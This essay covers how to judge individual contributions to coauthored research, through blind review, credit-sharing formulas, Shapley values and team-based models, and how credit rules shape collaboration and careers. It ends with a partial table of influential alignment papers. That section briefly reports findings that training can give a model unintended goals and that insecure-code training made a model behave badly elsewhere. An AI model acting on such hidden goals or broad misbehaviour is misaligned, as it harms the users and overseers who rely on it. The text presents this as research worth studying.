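The best-tested measure is to judge the work before seeing the names. Huber and colleagues say unbiased review requires, at a minimum, that authors and reviewers not know each other's identities. A hiring committee could ask someone outside it to remove the authors' names from two papers per candidate, then have members record their ratings before learning who wrote them. The experiment tested this in peer review, not hiring, and specialists may recognize a paper even without the names. Hiding names helps only with judging the paper, not with assigning credit, because a reader who doesn't know who the authors are can't tell which of them did the work.

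Close reading may also reduce the influence of names, since names made no difference for the internet proposals that received the most scrutiny. This evidence is weaker, because those proposals had already passed a screening and may have differed from the rest in other ways. It still suggests that a committee with 200 applicants would do better to read a few papers by each shortlisted person carefully than to skim everyone's.

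To divide the credit, a committee can ask a question such as "What did this person decide, make or discover that changed the result?" It should ask the same question about every author, regardless of fame, seniority or gender. The quiz experiments support the idea behind this, since gender stopped mattering when individual contributions were visible. But unlike a quiz score, a coauthor's answer is subjective and may repeat the bias the committee wants to remove. None of the studies described here tested this question.

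Comparing a candidate's solo and joint papers can also help. If the solo papers are as good as the joint ones, the committee has less reason to suspect that coauthors did most of the work on the joint papers. The tenure study shows that women received full credit for solo papers, but it did not test whether the comparison leads to fairer decisions. In fields where few people publish alone, papers written without the usual supervisor, or with several different groups, are a reasonable substitute for solo papers. Committees in those fields should not count a lack of solo papers against a candidate, and no committee should demand solo work only from women.

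Adding a fixed percentage to every woman's joint papers, or subtracting one from every famous author's, would be a mistake because the gender penalty differed by journal and type of coauthor, and the recruiters' bias depended on who was judging. Some credit formulas also use past reputation as an input, which would build in famous authors' advantage.

A large employer could test these measures on its own decisions by randomly choosing which evaluators see names, or which are asked the role question, and then comparing their ratings of the same papers. This would show whether the measure changed the ratings. To find out whether it made them more accurate, the employer would also need reliable records of who did what on those papers.

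## Calculating an individual's share of joint work

A committee can read a few papers closely and question the coauthors, but it can't do this for every paper by 200 applicants, so evaluators use formulas for comparisons on that scale. The simplest use only the byline, while others use citation records or results from the different teams a person has worked in. Some formulas calculate credit shares and others estimate what a person adds to a team, so two correct calculations can give very different numbers for the same person.

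### Equal and harmonic shares

Many publication counts give every author full credit for every paper, a practice called whole counting. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* shows the effect by comparing two Google Scholar profiles. Richard Feynman, who shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in physics, has 157 publications and an h-index of 62. A research software engineer who belongs to large experimental collaborations has 1,775 publications and an h-index of 239.

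Equal counting gives each of a paper's n authors 1/n of the credit, so four authors get 0.25 each, even if one worked on the paper for two years and another for two weeks.

Harmonic counting gives more to authors near the front of the byline. The share of the author in position i is

(1/i) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).

With four authors, the shares are 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. *Harmonic Allocation of Authorship Credit* (Hagen, 2008) revived this formula from a 1981 proposal and added a version for papers whose first and last authors contributed equally. This version ranks the last author second and splits the top two shares equally between the first and last authors. On a four-author paper, they get 0.36 each, the second author gets 0.16 and the third gets 0.12.

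Hagen recalculated the h-indices of 20 academics at a Norwegian faculty, giving each author only a share of a paper's citations. Switching from whole counting to harmonic shares changed 16 of the 20 scores and cut the highest from 20 to 10. Switching from equal to harmonic shares changed only seven, by two points at most. In this small sample, dividing credit at all changed the scores much more than choosing between equal and harmonic shares.

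Harmonic counting assumes that author order reflects contribution. Hagen saw no sign of alphabetical or random order in his sample, but the formula divides credit badly in fields that use either. Nautilus' *The Problem with Scientific Credit* mentions the paper reporting the discovery of the W and Z particles, which had 137 authors. The Nobel Prize went to the 105th, Carlo Rubbia, and the 126th, Simon van der Meer. Harmonic counting would give them 0.17% and 0.14% of the credit, and the first author 18%.

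Even an accurate author order shows only who contributed more, not how much more. Harmonic counting gives the first author of a four-author paper 0.48 of the credit, whether that person did 90% of the work or 40%.

### Position-weighted indices

Two recent proposals use weights chosen partly to discourage gift authorship. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) uses the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), in which each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two. An author's credit is 1 divided by the number for their position, so the first two authors get full credit, the third gets 1/2, the fourth 1/3 and the fifth 1/5.

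The reasoning is that gift authors usually appear late in the byline, where credit is low, and that a student and an adviser who write a paper together should lose nothing by collaborating. The credits add up to 2.83 for a four-author paper and about 3.4 for a very long byline, so each author's credit must be divided by the total to give a share of the paper. The scheme also treats a supervisor in last place as the smallest contributor, who would get 1/21 of a full credit on an eight-author paper. The paper's solution is for authors to order their names strictly by contribution, but this doesn't help an evaluator with papers already in print.

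*The α-Index* (Angelakis, 2026) gives the first author 67% of the credit for any paper with at least four authors. If there are m middle authors, the last author gets 23%/m and the middle authors divide the rest equally. The last author's share shrinks as middle authors are added because, in Angelakis's view, someone who takes credit for leading a project is also responsible for keeping unnecessary names off the paper.

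Oddly, the formula gives the last author of a five-author paper 7.7% and each middle author 8.4%, so the project's leader ranks below everyone else even if all three middle authors earned their places. The middle authors' combined share also rises with their number, from 21.5% for two to 30.7% for ten. Angelakis acknowledges that the penalty may be too severe for large teams and offers softer versions. One sets the last author's share at 0.23/√m, which always keeps it above each middle author's share.

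The table shows each author's share of credit for the same four-author paper under each rule, with the Fibonacci credits converted to shares. Some rows do not sum to exactly one because of rounding.

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Harmonic | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Harmonic, first and last equal | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
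| Fibonacci | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| α-index | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The first author's share ranges from 0.25 to 0.67, and the last author's from 0.12 to 0.36. Neither recent proposal bases its weights on measurements of who did what. Angelakis says that the default weights reflect a view of what authorship should reward, and that each field would need to test them against contribution statements, surveys and expert opinion. An employer who uses any of these rules should choose one that fits the field's convention before seeing how the candidates score.

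### Credit from papers cited together

Shen and Barabási (2014), in *Collective credit allocation in science*, ignore author order in their main method and use later citations instead. If researchers often cite a paper together with one author's other work, they probably see it as part of that author's research. The method has four steps:

1. Find every later paper that cites the focal paper.
2. List all the works that those papers cite, and count how many of them cite each work. The focal paper is on the list too, and its count is its total number of citations.
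3. For each work on the list, give every author of the focal paper 1/k if they are among the work's k authors, and 0 if they are not.
4. Multiply these fractions by the counts from step 2, add up each author's total, and divide by the sum of all the totals.

Author i's total is cᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼsⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is the fraction from step 3 and sⱼ is the count from step 2.

Suppose Rosa and Karl write a paper that ten later papers cite. Six of the ten also cite a paper that Rosa wrote alone, and two also cite one that Karl wrote with someone else. Rosa's total is 10 × 0.5 + 6 × 1 = 11, and Karl's is 10 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6. Rosa gets 65% of the credit and Karl 35%. If they had written all their papers on the topic together, they would get half each.

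Shen and Barabási tested the method on 63 Nobel Prize-winning papers with more than one author. To keep the prize from affecting the result, they report shares from before the award for their main examples. The laureates had the highest shares on 51 of the papers (81%). Albert Fert, for example, was third of nine authors on a prize-winning physics paper and got 24%, while his coauthors got 9–11% each. Harmonic counting would have given him 12%.

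Some of the failures are easy to explain. Alexei Filippenko was a coauthor of both papers behind the 2011 physics prize, which went to other people. The method gives him the highest share on each paper because later researchers often cited the two together. For a 1985 paper on cooling atoms with lasers, it gives Arthur Ashkin 40% and Steven Chu 24%, but Chu won the 1997 prize. Ashkin's share was larger because he had published important earlier work on the topic. When Shen and Barabási counted only works published after the 1985 paper, Chu had the larger share.

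Giving extra weight to first and corresponding authors improved the method's accuracy in chemistry and medicine but reduced it in physics.

The main objection is that the method measures who people think deserves the credit. Shen and Barabási agree, and say that it does not capture a person's precise role. The 1974 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Antony Hewish for the discovery of pulsars, although his student Jocelyn Bell had first noticed the signal. The method gives Hewish 25.0% of the credit for the paper and Bell 18.9%, slightly less than the third author's share. If the field overlooked Bell's contribution, her calculated share will understate it.

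A prize can also change the shares. William Phillips's share of another paper on cooling atoms jumped after he won the Nobel Prize for the work. Established researchers tend to get more credit than their junior coauthors under this method, so it reproduces the Matthew effect.

The method also works poorly for new papers, because citations take years to accumulate. In *Solving the cold-start problem in scientific credit allocation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm for new papers based on a co-citing network, which links papers that cite the same work. They too validated it on papers by Nobel laureates, so it may identify well-known contributors sooner without being better at finding overlooked ones. Letters from coauthors are better evidence for a hiring committee, and Shen and Barabási, who warn against using their algorithm alone, suggest that such letters could give a different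 picture.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, bases each person's share on what they add to the result. If team members join one at a time, each person's contribution is the increase in the result's value when they join. Their Shapley value is the average of these increases over every possible order of joining.

In an earlier example, only Ana could design a drug and only Ben could make it. If the drug is worth 10, whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds 10. Averaged over the two possible orders, each person adds 5, and the two values sum to the drug's full worth. Losing either person would still reduce the total by 10.

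Now add Cara, who can improve the finished drug by 2 but can't do anything without it. There are six possible orders.

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Cara adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cara | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Ana, Cara, Ben | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Ben, Ana, Cara | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben, Cara, Ana | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara, Ana, Ben | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Cara, Ben, Ana | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5.67** | **5.67** | **0.67** |

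Cara gets only 0.67 although the drug would lose 2 without her, because her work depends on the other two.

For larger teams, a formula replaces the list of orders:

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here v(S) is the value a group S could produce, s is the number of people in S, and the sum covers every group that leaves out person i, including the empty group. This is the only rule that always meets four conditions: the shares add up to the full value, people who add the same amount to every group get equal shares, people who never add anything get zero, and each person's share of two projects combined equals the sum of their shares of each project.

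These properties make Shapley values a reasonable way to divide a fixed sum, such as prize money, but they can mislead a funder. If Ana and Ben could each have made the whole drug alone, they would still get 5 apiece. A funder therefore can't tell from a Shapley value of 5 whether the project could have succeeded without that person.

The bigger difficulty is finding the inputs. The formula requires the value that every possible group would have produced, which means 31 values for a team of five and 1,023 for a team of ten. We usually observe only the full team's value and have to guess the rest, and those guesses can change the shares a lot. If Ana could have hired a replacement for Ben and produced a drug worth 8, her Shapley value would rise from 5 to 9 and Ben's would fall to 1. Coauthors on a team of two or three may be able to sensibly estimate what would have happened without each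 person. For a team of 20, almost all the inputs would be guesses, so the Shapley value would look more precise than it is.

### Learning from changing teams

People who change collaborators provide some of the information needed to separate individual contributions. Suppose A, B and C work in pairs, and each pair's output is the sum of its members' contributions. A and B produce 10, A and C produce 6, and B and C produce 8, for a total of 24. Each person is in two pairs, so this total counts everyone's contribution twice, and the three contributions add up to 12. Subtracting each pair's output from 12 gives the third person's contribution, which is 4 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C.

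If A and B always work together, the calculation can't separate their contributions. Suppose they produce 10 together and 12 when C joins. C then contributes 2, but A and B could contribute 5 each or 9 and 1, and more papers by the same two people would not show which split is right.

Changing partners is not always enough. Suppose two professors each write one paper with each of two students.

| Paper | Output | One solution | Another solution |
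|---|---|---|---|
| Professor 1 and student 1 | 10 | 7 + 3 | 4 + 6 |
| Professor 1 and student 2 | 8 | 7 + 1 | 4 + 4 |
| Professor 2 and student 1 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 1 + 6 |
| Professor 2 and student 2 | 5 | 4 + 1 | 1 + 4 |

Both solutions fit all four papers exactly. The data show that professor 1 contributes 3 more than professor 2, and that student 1 contributes 2 more than student 2. They can't show how credit divides between professors and students, because adding the same amount to both professors and subtracting it from both students leaves every total unchanged. A committee judging a junior researcher often wants to know this division. In this example, a solo paper by any of the four, or a joint paper by the two students, would determine it.

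Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, applies the same idea to thousands of people at once. His basic model is

output = λ × (sum of the members' contributions) + other factors,

where λ depends on the size of the team. It resembles the "plus-minus" statistic in team sports, which rates players by how well a team does with and without them. In his sample of economists, λ is 1 for a solo paper, 0.67 for two authors and 0.48 for three. Two equally able economists therefore write a paper that scores 34% higher than either would alone (2 × 0.67 = 1.34), and three write one that scores 44% higher.

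The model measures output by the quality of the journal that published the paper, so a good paper in a minor journal counts as low output for its authors. The model also treats a team only as a collection of people, so it can't separate their ability from the effect of a well-equipped laboratory or a long partnership.

### When contributions do not add up

If a brilliant analyst achieves little with bad data and a great deal with good data, no single number describes the analyst's contribution. In *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) estimated how team members' abilities combine. They studied 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents, using citations to measure impact. Jones, an economist, also proposed the burden-of-knowledge explanation for the growth of teams.

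Their model gives each person an index, a, and predicts a team's impact from an average of its members' indices:

impact = β × [(a₁^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ).

Here β is the advantage of team size, and ρ determines whose ability matters most. When ρ is 1, the formula uses the ordinary average. A large positive ρ brings the result close to the strongest member's index, and a large negative ρ to the weakest member's.

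Ahmadpoor and Jones found that team impact was typically near the harmonic average, where ρ is −1. Harmonic counting is an unrelated method that uses only author order. For two people with indices of 9 and 3, the ordinary average is 6 and the harmonic average is 4.5. Raising the weaker person's index by 1 would increase the harmonic average by about 1.04, compared with about 0.12 for the stronger person.

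The choice of average also affects estimates of an author's ability from a joint paper. Leaving β aside, suppose a two-author paper has an impact of 4.5 and one author has an index of 3. The other author's index would be 6 if impact follows the ordinary average and 9 if it follows the harmonic average. A formula that assumes contributions are additive may therefore underrate strong researchers who work with weaker colleagues.

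Another explanation for the low impact of mixed teams is that strong researchers put less effort into papers with weaker colleagues, or save their best ideas for other projects. Citation records can't show whether these choices or the members' combined ability limited a team's impact.

Bonhomme also found that people's contributions depend on their partners. He sorted economists into four groups by estimated ability and compared the average journal scores of different pairs. For an economist in the second-highest group, replacing a partner from the same group with one from the top group raised the score by about 6 points, from 3.8 to 10.1. For an economist in the top group, the same replacement raised it by about 13 points, from 10.1 to 23.3.

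The two studies partly agree on mixed pairs. In each of Bonhomme's top two groups, economists paired with someone from their own group scored about 50% higher than alone. After allowing for that increase, a pair with one member from each of these groups scored about midway between the harmonic and ordinary averages of their solo scores. Journal quality and citations are different measures, so the remaining gap between the studies may not mean much.

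These interactions explained only 1.5–2.5% of the variation in scores on two-author economics papers and 5–8% of the variation in citations to two-inventor patents. Simple addition may therefore be adequate for describing a whole field, but it is riskier for comparing two outstanding candidates, because the interactions were strongest among top performers.

### Few papers and chosen collaborators

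Most researchers haven't written enough papers for these methods to estimate their contribution precisely. Bonhomme's main sample included only economists with at least five articles between 1995 and 1999, which left 6,509 of the original 62,615. When he dropped the minimum, the model could separate the contributions of 44,852 economists in one part of the network, but the estimates were much noisier.

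Five papers are still very few. For solo papers in his sample, journal quality had a standard deviation of about 5.7 points between authors, and other factors added a standard deviation of about 8.0 points between papers by the same author. An estimate from five solo papers has a standard error of 8.0/√5, or about 3.6 points, and a 95% range of roughly 7 points either way, which is more than the typical difference between two economists. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the standard deviation between authors would take about 31 solo papers. These figures are rough because journal scores are highly skewed. Estimates from joint papers are usually even less precise because the model also has to estimate the coauthors' contributions.

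Noise also makes people look more different than they are, because some get lucky and others don't. Without a correction for this, Bonhomme's estimate of the variation in authors' abilities was over two-thirds too high for two-author papers and nearly twice what it should have been for three-author papers. A ranking based on uncorrected estimates will tend to put lucky people with short records at the top.

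Another problem is how people choose collaborators. Bonhomme's model allows able people to prefer working together, but it assumes that they don't know in advance which projects will turn out unusually well. Suppose Dana's teams average 10 when she takes part and 6 when she doesn't. The model would credit her with 4. But if she joins only after a successful pilot study, and those projects would have averaged 9 without her, she adds only 1. Data from more papers would reduce the random error in the estimate but wouldn't correct this bias.

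Assumptions about how teams form can change the results considerably. In Bonhomme's main model, differences between inventors explained 30% of the variation in citations to two-inventor patents. When he estimated team formation and output together, the figure fell to 9%. For economists, it fell from 29% to 22%. An employer could avoid the problem by assigning people to teams at random, but few researchers would accept that for a project lasting several years.

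The model also assumes that each person's ability stays constant, which is why Bonhomme used only five years of data. A longer period would give more papers per person, but someone who was a student at the start of a ten-year period might be a much better researcher by the end. Early-career researchers are hard to assess over a short or long period because they have few papers and their ability is changing fastest.

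Before relying on an estimate from changing teams, an evaluator should check several things:

- The person has worked with different people, and their coauthors have also worked without them.
- The network includes solo papers or other combinations that separate each person's contribution, unlike the papers by the professors and students.
- The person has enough papers for the standard error to be smaller than the differences that matter.
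- They did not usually join projects that already looked successful.
- The measure of output means the same thing for every paper in the comparison.

Few job candidates will meet all of these conditions. The method works better for studying large groups, where errors for individuals can partly cancel out, than for choosing between two people.

### When to report a range

An evaluator should report a range when several answers fit the evidence. In the example with the professors and students, if we assume only that nobody's contribution is negative, professor 1's contribution could be anywhere from 3 to 8, which is 30–80% of the paper with student 1. The data don't make the midpoint of 55% any likelier than 35% or 75%, even though a single figure would look more informative.

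Further evidence can narrow the range. If student 1 later wrote a solo paper with an output of 6, and had contributed as much to the joint papers, professor 1's contribution would be 4. A contribution statement or a coauthor's account may also rule out one end of the range, even if it doesn't give an exact figure.

The ranges for different authors depend on each other because the shares must add up to 100%. If professor 1 contributed 80% of the paper, student 1 contributed 20%. A committee considering both of them for jobs can't credit each with the top of their range.

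A single number is appropriate when people have agreed on a rule in advance. Four coauthors who decide to split prize money equally can use 0.25 each without claiming that they did equal work. A single number is also enough when every plausible estimate of a person's share leads to the same decision. If a department would hire a candidate whether she contributed 20% or 60% of her main paper, it doesn't need a better estimate. If it would hire her only if she contributed more than 40%, it should ask her coauthors what she did before it tries another formula.

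## How credit rules change the decision to collaborate

Researchers who know how a committee or funder counts joint papers can plan their collaborations accordingly. A rule meant to divide credit for finished work therefore also affects who works together on the next project.

### Full credit and divided credit

Suppose two researchers can each spend a year on a solo paper worth 10, or spend the year together on a paper worth 14. If their employer credits each of them with the full 14, they will collaborate, although two solo papers would have been worth 20 in total. If each gets half the credit, the joint paper earns them only 7 apiece and they will work alone. If the joint paper is worth 24, they will collaborate under either rule, because 24 and 12 are both more than 10.

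The table shows how much a joint paper must be worth before people prefer it, if each of them could write a solo paper worth 10 in the same time.

| Credit per author | Two authors | Four authors | Nine authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full value | over 10 | over 10 | over 10 |
| 1/√n of the value | over 14.1 | over 20 | over 30 |
| 1/n of the value | over 20 | over 40 | over 90 |

Only the last row matches the value of the solo papers they give up. The economists Joshua Gans and Fiona Murray reached a similar conclusion in *Credit History* (2014). In their model, a senior scientist can either bring a junior colleague into a project or publish interim results and let the colleague publish the follow-up. If coauthors' shares of the credit add up to more than one, some people will write together when separate papers would have been more efficient.

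Equal shares have their own drawback, credit dilution, in which each added author reduces everyone else's share. Suppose the two authors who wrote the paper worth 24 could bring in a statistician who would raise its value to 30. Their credit would fall from 12 each to 10, so they would leave her out, even if she could produce only 4 alone. Unequal shares would solve this. If each original author received 12.5 and the statistician received 5, all three would gain.

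Dividing a simple count of papers among coauthors is worse, because the count ignores quality. Each of two coauthors gets credit for half a paper, whether its quality is rated 14 or 24. They would collaborate only if working together let them finish in less than half the time a solo paper takes.

AI tools could change these decisions by making people more productive alone. If an AI assistant raised the value of a solo paper from 10 to 13 and the joint paper stayed at 24, equal shares would now favour working alone, while full credit would still favour collaboration. The effect of AI on team size may therefore depend partly on how employers count credit. Researchers could test this by comparing team sizes at employers with different counting rules before and after they adopted the same tools.

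### What scientists' choices imply

*Exploring Trade-offs in the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bikard, Murray and Gans, 2015) is a study of how scientists decide whether to collaborate. Collaboration can improve a paper, but it takes time from other papers and coauthors have to share the credit. The researchers used three decades of publications by 661 MIT faculty scientists to estimate whether joint work paid off for them.

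If each of n authors gets 1/n of the credit for a paper's citations, papers with more than three authors were a poor choice on average, according to Gans and Murray's summary, *Scientific Teamwork* (2016). Yet the scientists studied kept joining larger teams. Among rules of the form (1/n)^b, the one that best explained their choices had b = 1/2, which gives each author 1/√n of the credit. Under that rule, four authors each get half the credit, which adds up to two papers' worth. Our two researchers would write a joint paper worth 15, for 10.6 each, and give up solo papers worth 20 in total.

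The 1/√n rule is inferred from scientists' behaviour, not from records of how committees awarded credit. It assumes that scientists want as many credited citations as possible, after allowing for the drawbacks of collaborating. If they also collaborate to learn a technique, train students or use someone's equipment, the same choices could make sense even if each of n coauthors received only 1/n of the credit. The economists' tenure records are more direct evidence that shares of credit can add up to more than one, because men gained almost as much from a joint paper as from a solo one.

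### Trading names to meet a target

A publication target that counts every paper in full rewards people for trading authorship. Suppose two researchers each write two papers a year. If each adds the other as a gift author, both report four papers without doing any more work. If each of a paper's n authors gets 1/n of the credit, both researchers still total two papers and gain nothing. With 1/√n, each would total about 2.8, so some of the incentive would remain.

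Researchers still have other motives for gift authorship when credit is divided. A PhD student may add a department head who can influence her next contract. An unknown researcher may add a famous one because reviewers are kinder to famous authors. The unknown researcher would gain from giving away half the credit if the famous name more than doubled the paper's expected value.

Surveys can measure how often gift authorship occurs, but not how much of it is caused by publication targets. Better evidence would come from comparing an employer that switched from counting a paper in full for each author to dividing it among them with similar employers that did not switch. Shorter bylines after the switch would not be enough to show that gift authorship had fallen, because authors might also have dropped people who deserved a place, so someone would have to ask the authors who had done what.

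### Author order and willingness to publish together

Author order affects collaboration too, because people can predict how readers will interpret it. In *First-author conditions*, Engers and colleagues (1999) modelled coauthors who know that employers will use their papers to judge who contributed more. They found that alphabetical order can persist even though it tells employers nothing about contribution, and that coauthors would never settle on always listing themselves by contribution. Research quality in the model is lower than it would be if authors had to list themselves by contribution, because extra effort that isn't visible in the byline does less for an author's reputation.

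Handfield and Zollman (2025) point out in *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* that the prediction about contribution order is wrong for most fields. In their model, conventions develop gradually and either kind can last. They also examine whether people will publish together at all, whereas Engers and colleagues assumed they would. In the model, two researchers find out how much each has contributed, then decide whether to publish jointly or publish their parts separately.

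Suppose the two parts are worth 100 in total and a joint paper is worth 105. If the names always appear in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, and readers expect equal contributions, each author gets 52.5 in credit. If the larger contributor comes first and readers assume that first authors do 65% of the work, the first author gets about 68 and the second about 37.

| Value of each person's part | Fixed order | Larger contributor first |
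|---|---|---|
| 52 and 48 | Both gain from a joint paper | Second author would do better alone |
| 65 and 35 | Larger contributor would do better alone | Both gain from a joint paper |
| 90 and 10 | Larger contributor would do better alone | Larger contributor would do better alone |

Handfield and Zollman tried many combinations of contributions and found that ordering authors by contribution usually led to fewer failed collaborations. A fixed order did slightly better in some cases, generally when joint work was fairly valuable and everyone expected very unequal contributions.

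They describe the model as very preliminary. It covers only two people and assumes that each can leave the collaboration with a publishable part, which would be hard for a surgeon and an analyst who share one set of recordings. Another two-person model, in *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), differs on quality. Ackerman and Brânzei found that alphabetical order can lead to better research, while ordering by contribution leads to more collaboration and more papers. The theory gives some reason to expect more joint work when order reflects contribution, but it doesn't settle which convention produces better papers.

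There is also evidence that economists choose coauthors with alphabetical order in mind. An able economist with a late surname will usually be listed second on a joint paper, so working alone is more attractive. In *Collaboration Incentives*, Ong, Chan and colleagues (2018) argue that earlier studies of surnames overlooked this choice. In a 2015 version of their study, economists with later surnames had higher citation ranks for their solo papers and lower ones for their joint papers. The pattern also appeared when they compared economics with management, where alphabetical order is not customary. It came mainly from lower-tier journals, perhaps because authors who publish there have fewer potential partners. Some of the career advantage of an early surname may therefore come from having better coauthors.

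### When unfair credit improves the choice of projects

Credit rules can also lead too many people to work on the same problem. Suppose project A is worth 10 and project B is worth 4, and each of two researchers is certain to succeed at whichever they choose. If both choose A and split the credit, each gets 5, which is more than the 4 available for B. So both choose A, and together they produce 10 instead of the 14 they would produce by working on separate projects.

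Two computer scientists showed in 2011 that awarding credit unfairly can correct this. A funder could award 6 for project B, more than it is worth, and one researcher would switch to it. The funder could also give the better-known researcher all the credit for A whenever both succeed, and the other would then prefer B. In the 2011 model, which covers many researchers and projects with uncertain results, there is always an uneven way of awarding credit that leads to the best overall choice of projects.

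One proposed solution ranks researchers and gives nearly all the credit for a project to the highest-ranked person who succeeds at it. This is a weak defence of the Matthew effect because the model assumes a fixed number of researchers, while in practice people near the bottom of the ranking might leave. A funder who wants more work on a neglected problem would do better to increase the reward for that problem.

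### Careers in fields with large teams

As teams grow, a smaller share of authors can lead a paper. Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh (2018), in *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, studied three disciplines over half a century. Their data covered more than 100,000 careers, according to Social Work Today. The share of scientists who spent their whole careers as supporting authors rose from 25% in the 1960s to 60%. The time it took for half of a starting cohort to leave also fell, from 35 years for scientists who started in the 1960s to five years for those who started in the 2010s.

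Larger teams and short careers could produce much of this increase without any change in how employers assign credit. Suppose every paper has one leader, each author is equally likely to lead, and someone writes three papers before leaving research. The chance of never leading one is 12.5% in teams of two and 51% in teams of five. Committees should be cautious about using early results to predict who will stay in research, because Milojević and colleagues found that early productivity, citations and collaboration were not reliable predictors.

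Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science*, tested whether larger teams make it harder for young scientists to establish themselves. They followed people who earned US doctorates in 217 fields between 1969 and 2004, and examined how their careers varied with the average number of authors per paper in their field when they graduated. Among those who started in academia, each additional author in that average was associated with a 25% lower chance of a tenure-track job, a 28% lower chance of tenure and an 11% lower chance of leading federally funded research.

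The analysis uses the field's average because someone who joins larger teams may publish more and get ahead of other candidates, but this does not create more jobs. It compares this to an exam graded on a curve, where one student can do better by studying more but the whole class cannot.

Their explanation is that committees and funders can't see what a young scientist contributed to a large team's paper, so they prefer people with established reputations. Women and foreign-born scientists had an additional disadvantage of about 5% per author in getting tenure-track jobs, as one would expect if evaluators rely more on assumptions when they have less information. But women had no significant additional disadvantage in getting tenure.

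The estimates may be too large. They imply that the growth in average team size over the period, 1.8 authors, would have reduced the chance of a tenure-track job by about 40%. The share of scientists in such jobs 10–12 years after their doctorate fell by only about 32%, from 39.6% to 27.1%. Either something else improved their prospects, or team size had a smaller effect than estimated.

Growing laboratories may also train more students and postdocs for each permanent job, which would hurt young scientists' prospects even if every committee knew exactly who had done what. Andalón and colleagues did check whether the end of mandatory retirement in 1994 explained their result, and found that the association with team size was stronger before then.

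In Research Professional News' *Study finds that as the average team size grows*, Donna Ginther, one of the study's authors, recommends more information on individual contributions and more small teams. Better information could help committees choose between young candidates, but it would give young scientists more jobs overall only if employers and funders moved money to them from established researchers.

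### Choices for a manager or funder

A manager should agree on authorship with the team in writing before the work starts, but promising everyone authorship at that point can weaken the incentive to contribute. In *Markets for Scientific Attribution* (2014), Gans and Murray modelled a senior scientist who can decide on a junior colleague's authorship before or after the work. Waiting was best if the senior scientist had committed to include the junior only for a significant contribution. Readers could then take the junior's name as evidence of real work, which gave the junior more reason to contribute.

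The arrangement works only if the senior scientist keeps the promise, and the surveys of ghost authorship suggest that some would not. A good compromise is to agree on the criteria at the start, apply them at the end, and name someone outside the project to settle disputes. An agreement for three people might include these terms:

- Mei will run the experiments and be first author if she completes them.
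- Omar will design the analysis and be second author. If he also has to redesign the experiments, the team will reconsider the order.
- Ruth will be last author if she helps to design the study and interpret the results. Obtaining the grant is not enough.
- The team will review these terms whenever someone joins, leaves or takes over a task, and again before submitting the paper.

If Mei left after two months and Omar finished the experiments, she would lose her right to first place on the author list. Only the last term would require the team to decide who should take it.

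Employers should reward support work separately from authorship. If a statistician gets credit for advising other teams in her own job evaluation, those teams can get her help without losing part of their credit. She should still be an author when her contribution meets the criteria for authorship.

Funders and employers should also state their counting rule before people choose projects, since a rule announced afterwards can't influence that choice and may penalize people who planned for a different one. If they count papers, dividing the credit for each paper among its authors will discourage researchers from adding each other's names to papers, but they also need to consider quality so that worthwhile joint projects are still rewarded. When there are few candidates, it is better to ask each for three papers and an account of what they contributed. Gift authorship would then be of little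 use, because the candidate would have no contribution to describe.

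## Team sizes behind influential alignment research

Alignment research is young enough that a funder can look at its influential works one by one. In the table below, works from independent groups have 3 to 8 authors, while those from frontier labs since 2022 have 10 to 51. This is weak evidence about the best team size, because the labs mostly did different work with far greater resources.

### Thirteen influential works

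A work belongs in the table if it introduced a problem, method or finding that later alignment researchers built on or that AI companies adopted. Surveys don't count, nor do reports announcing new AI models. There is no minimum number of citations, so someone else applying this rule could choose different works.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out practical research problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) trained systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. InstructGPT (2022) used that approach to make a language model follow instructions, and Constitutional AI (2022) replaced part of the human feedback with feedback from an AI model that followed written principles. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) argues that training could produce a system with a goal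 its developers did not intend. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated questions.

The other seven are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *Zoom In* (2020) proposed studying networks through small groups of connected neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored why single neurons are hard to interpret. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how a small language model works out which name completes a sentence, and *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons. The last three use a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), from a small AI company, tested it mainly on artificial data. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse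 Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to language models. (Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the former, is not the Cunningham who measured the growth of author lists.)

| Work | Year | Authors | Where they worked | Kind of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 2016 | 6 | Google, OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley | Research agenda |
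| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | 2017 | 6 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Training method |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | 2019 | 5 | Independent, including the nonprofit MIRI | Theory |
| *Zoom In* | 2020 | 6 | OpenAI | Research agenda with case studies |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 20 | OpenAI | Training method |
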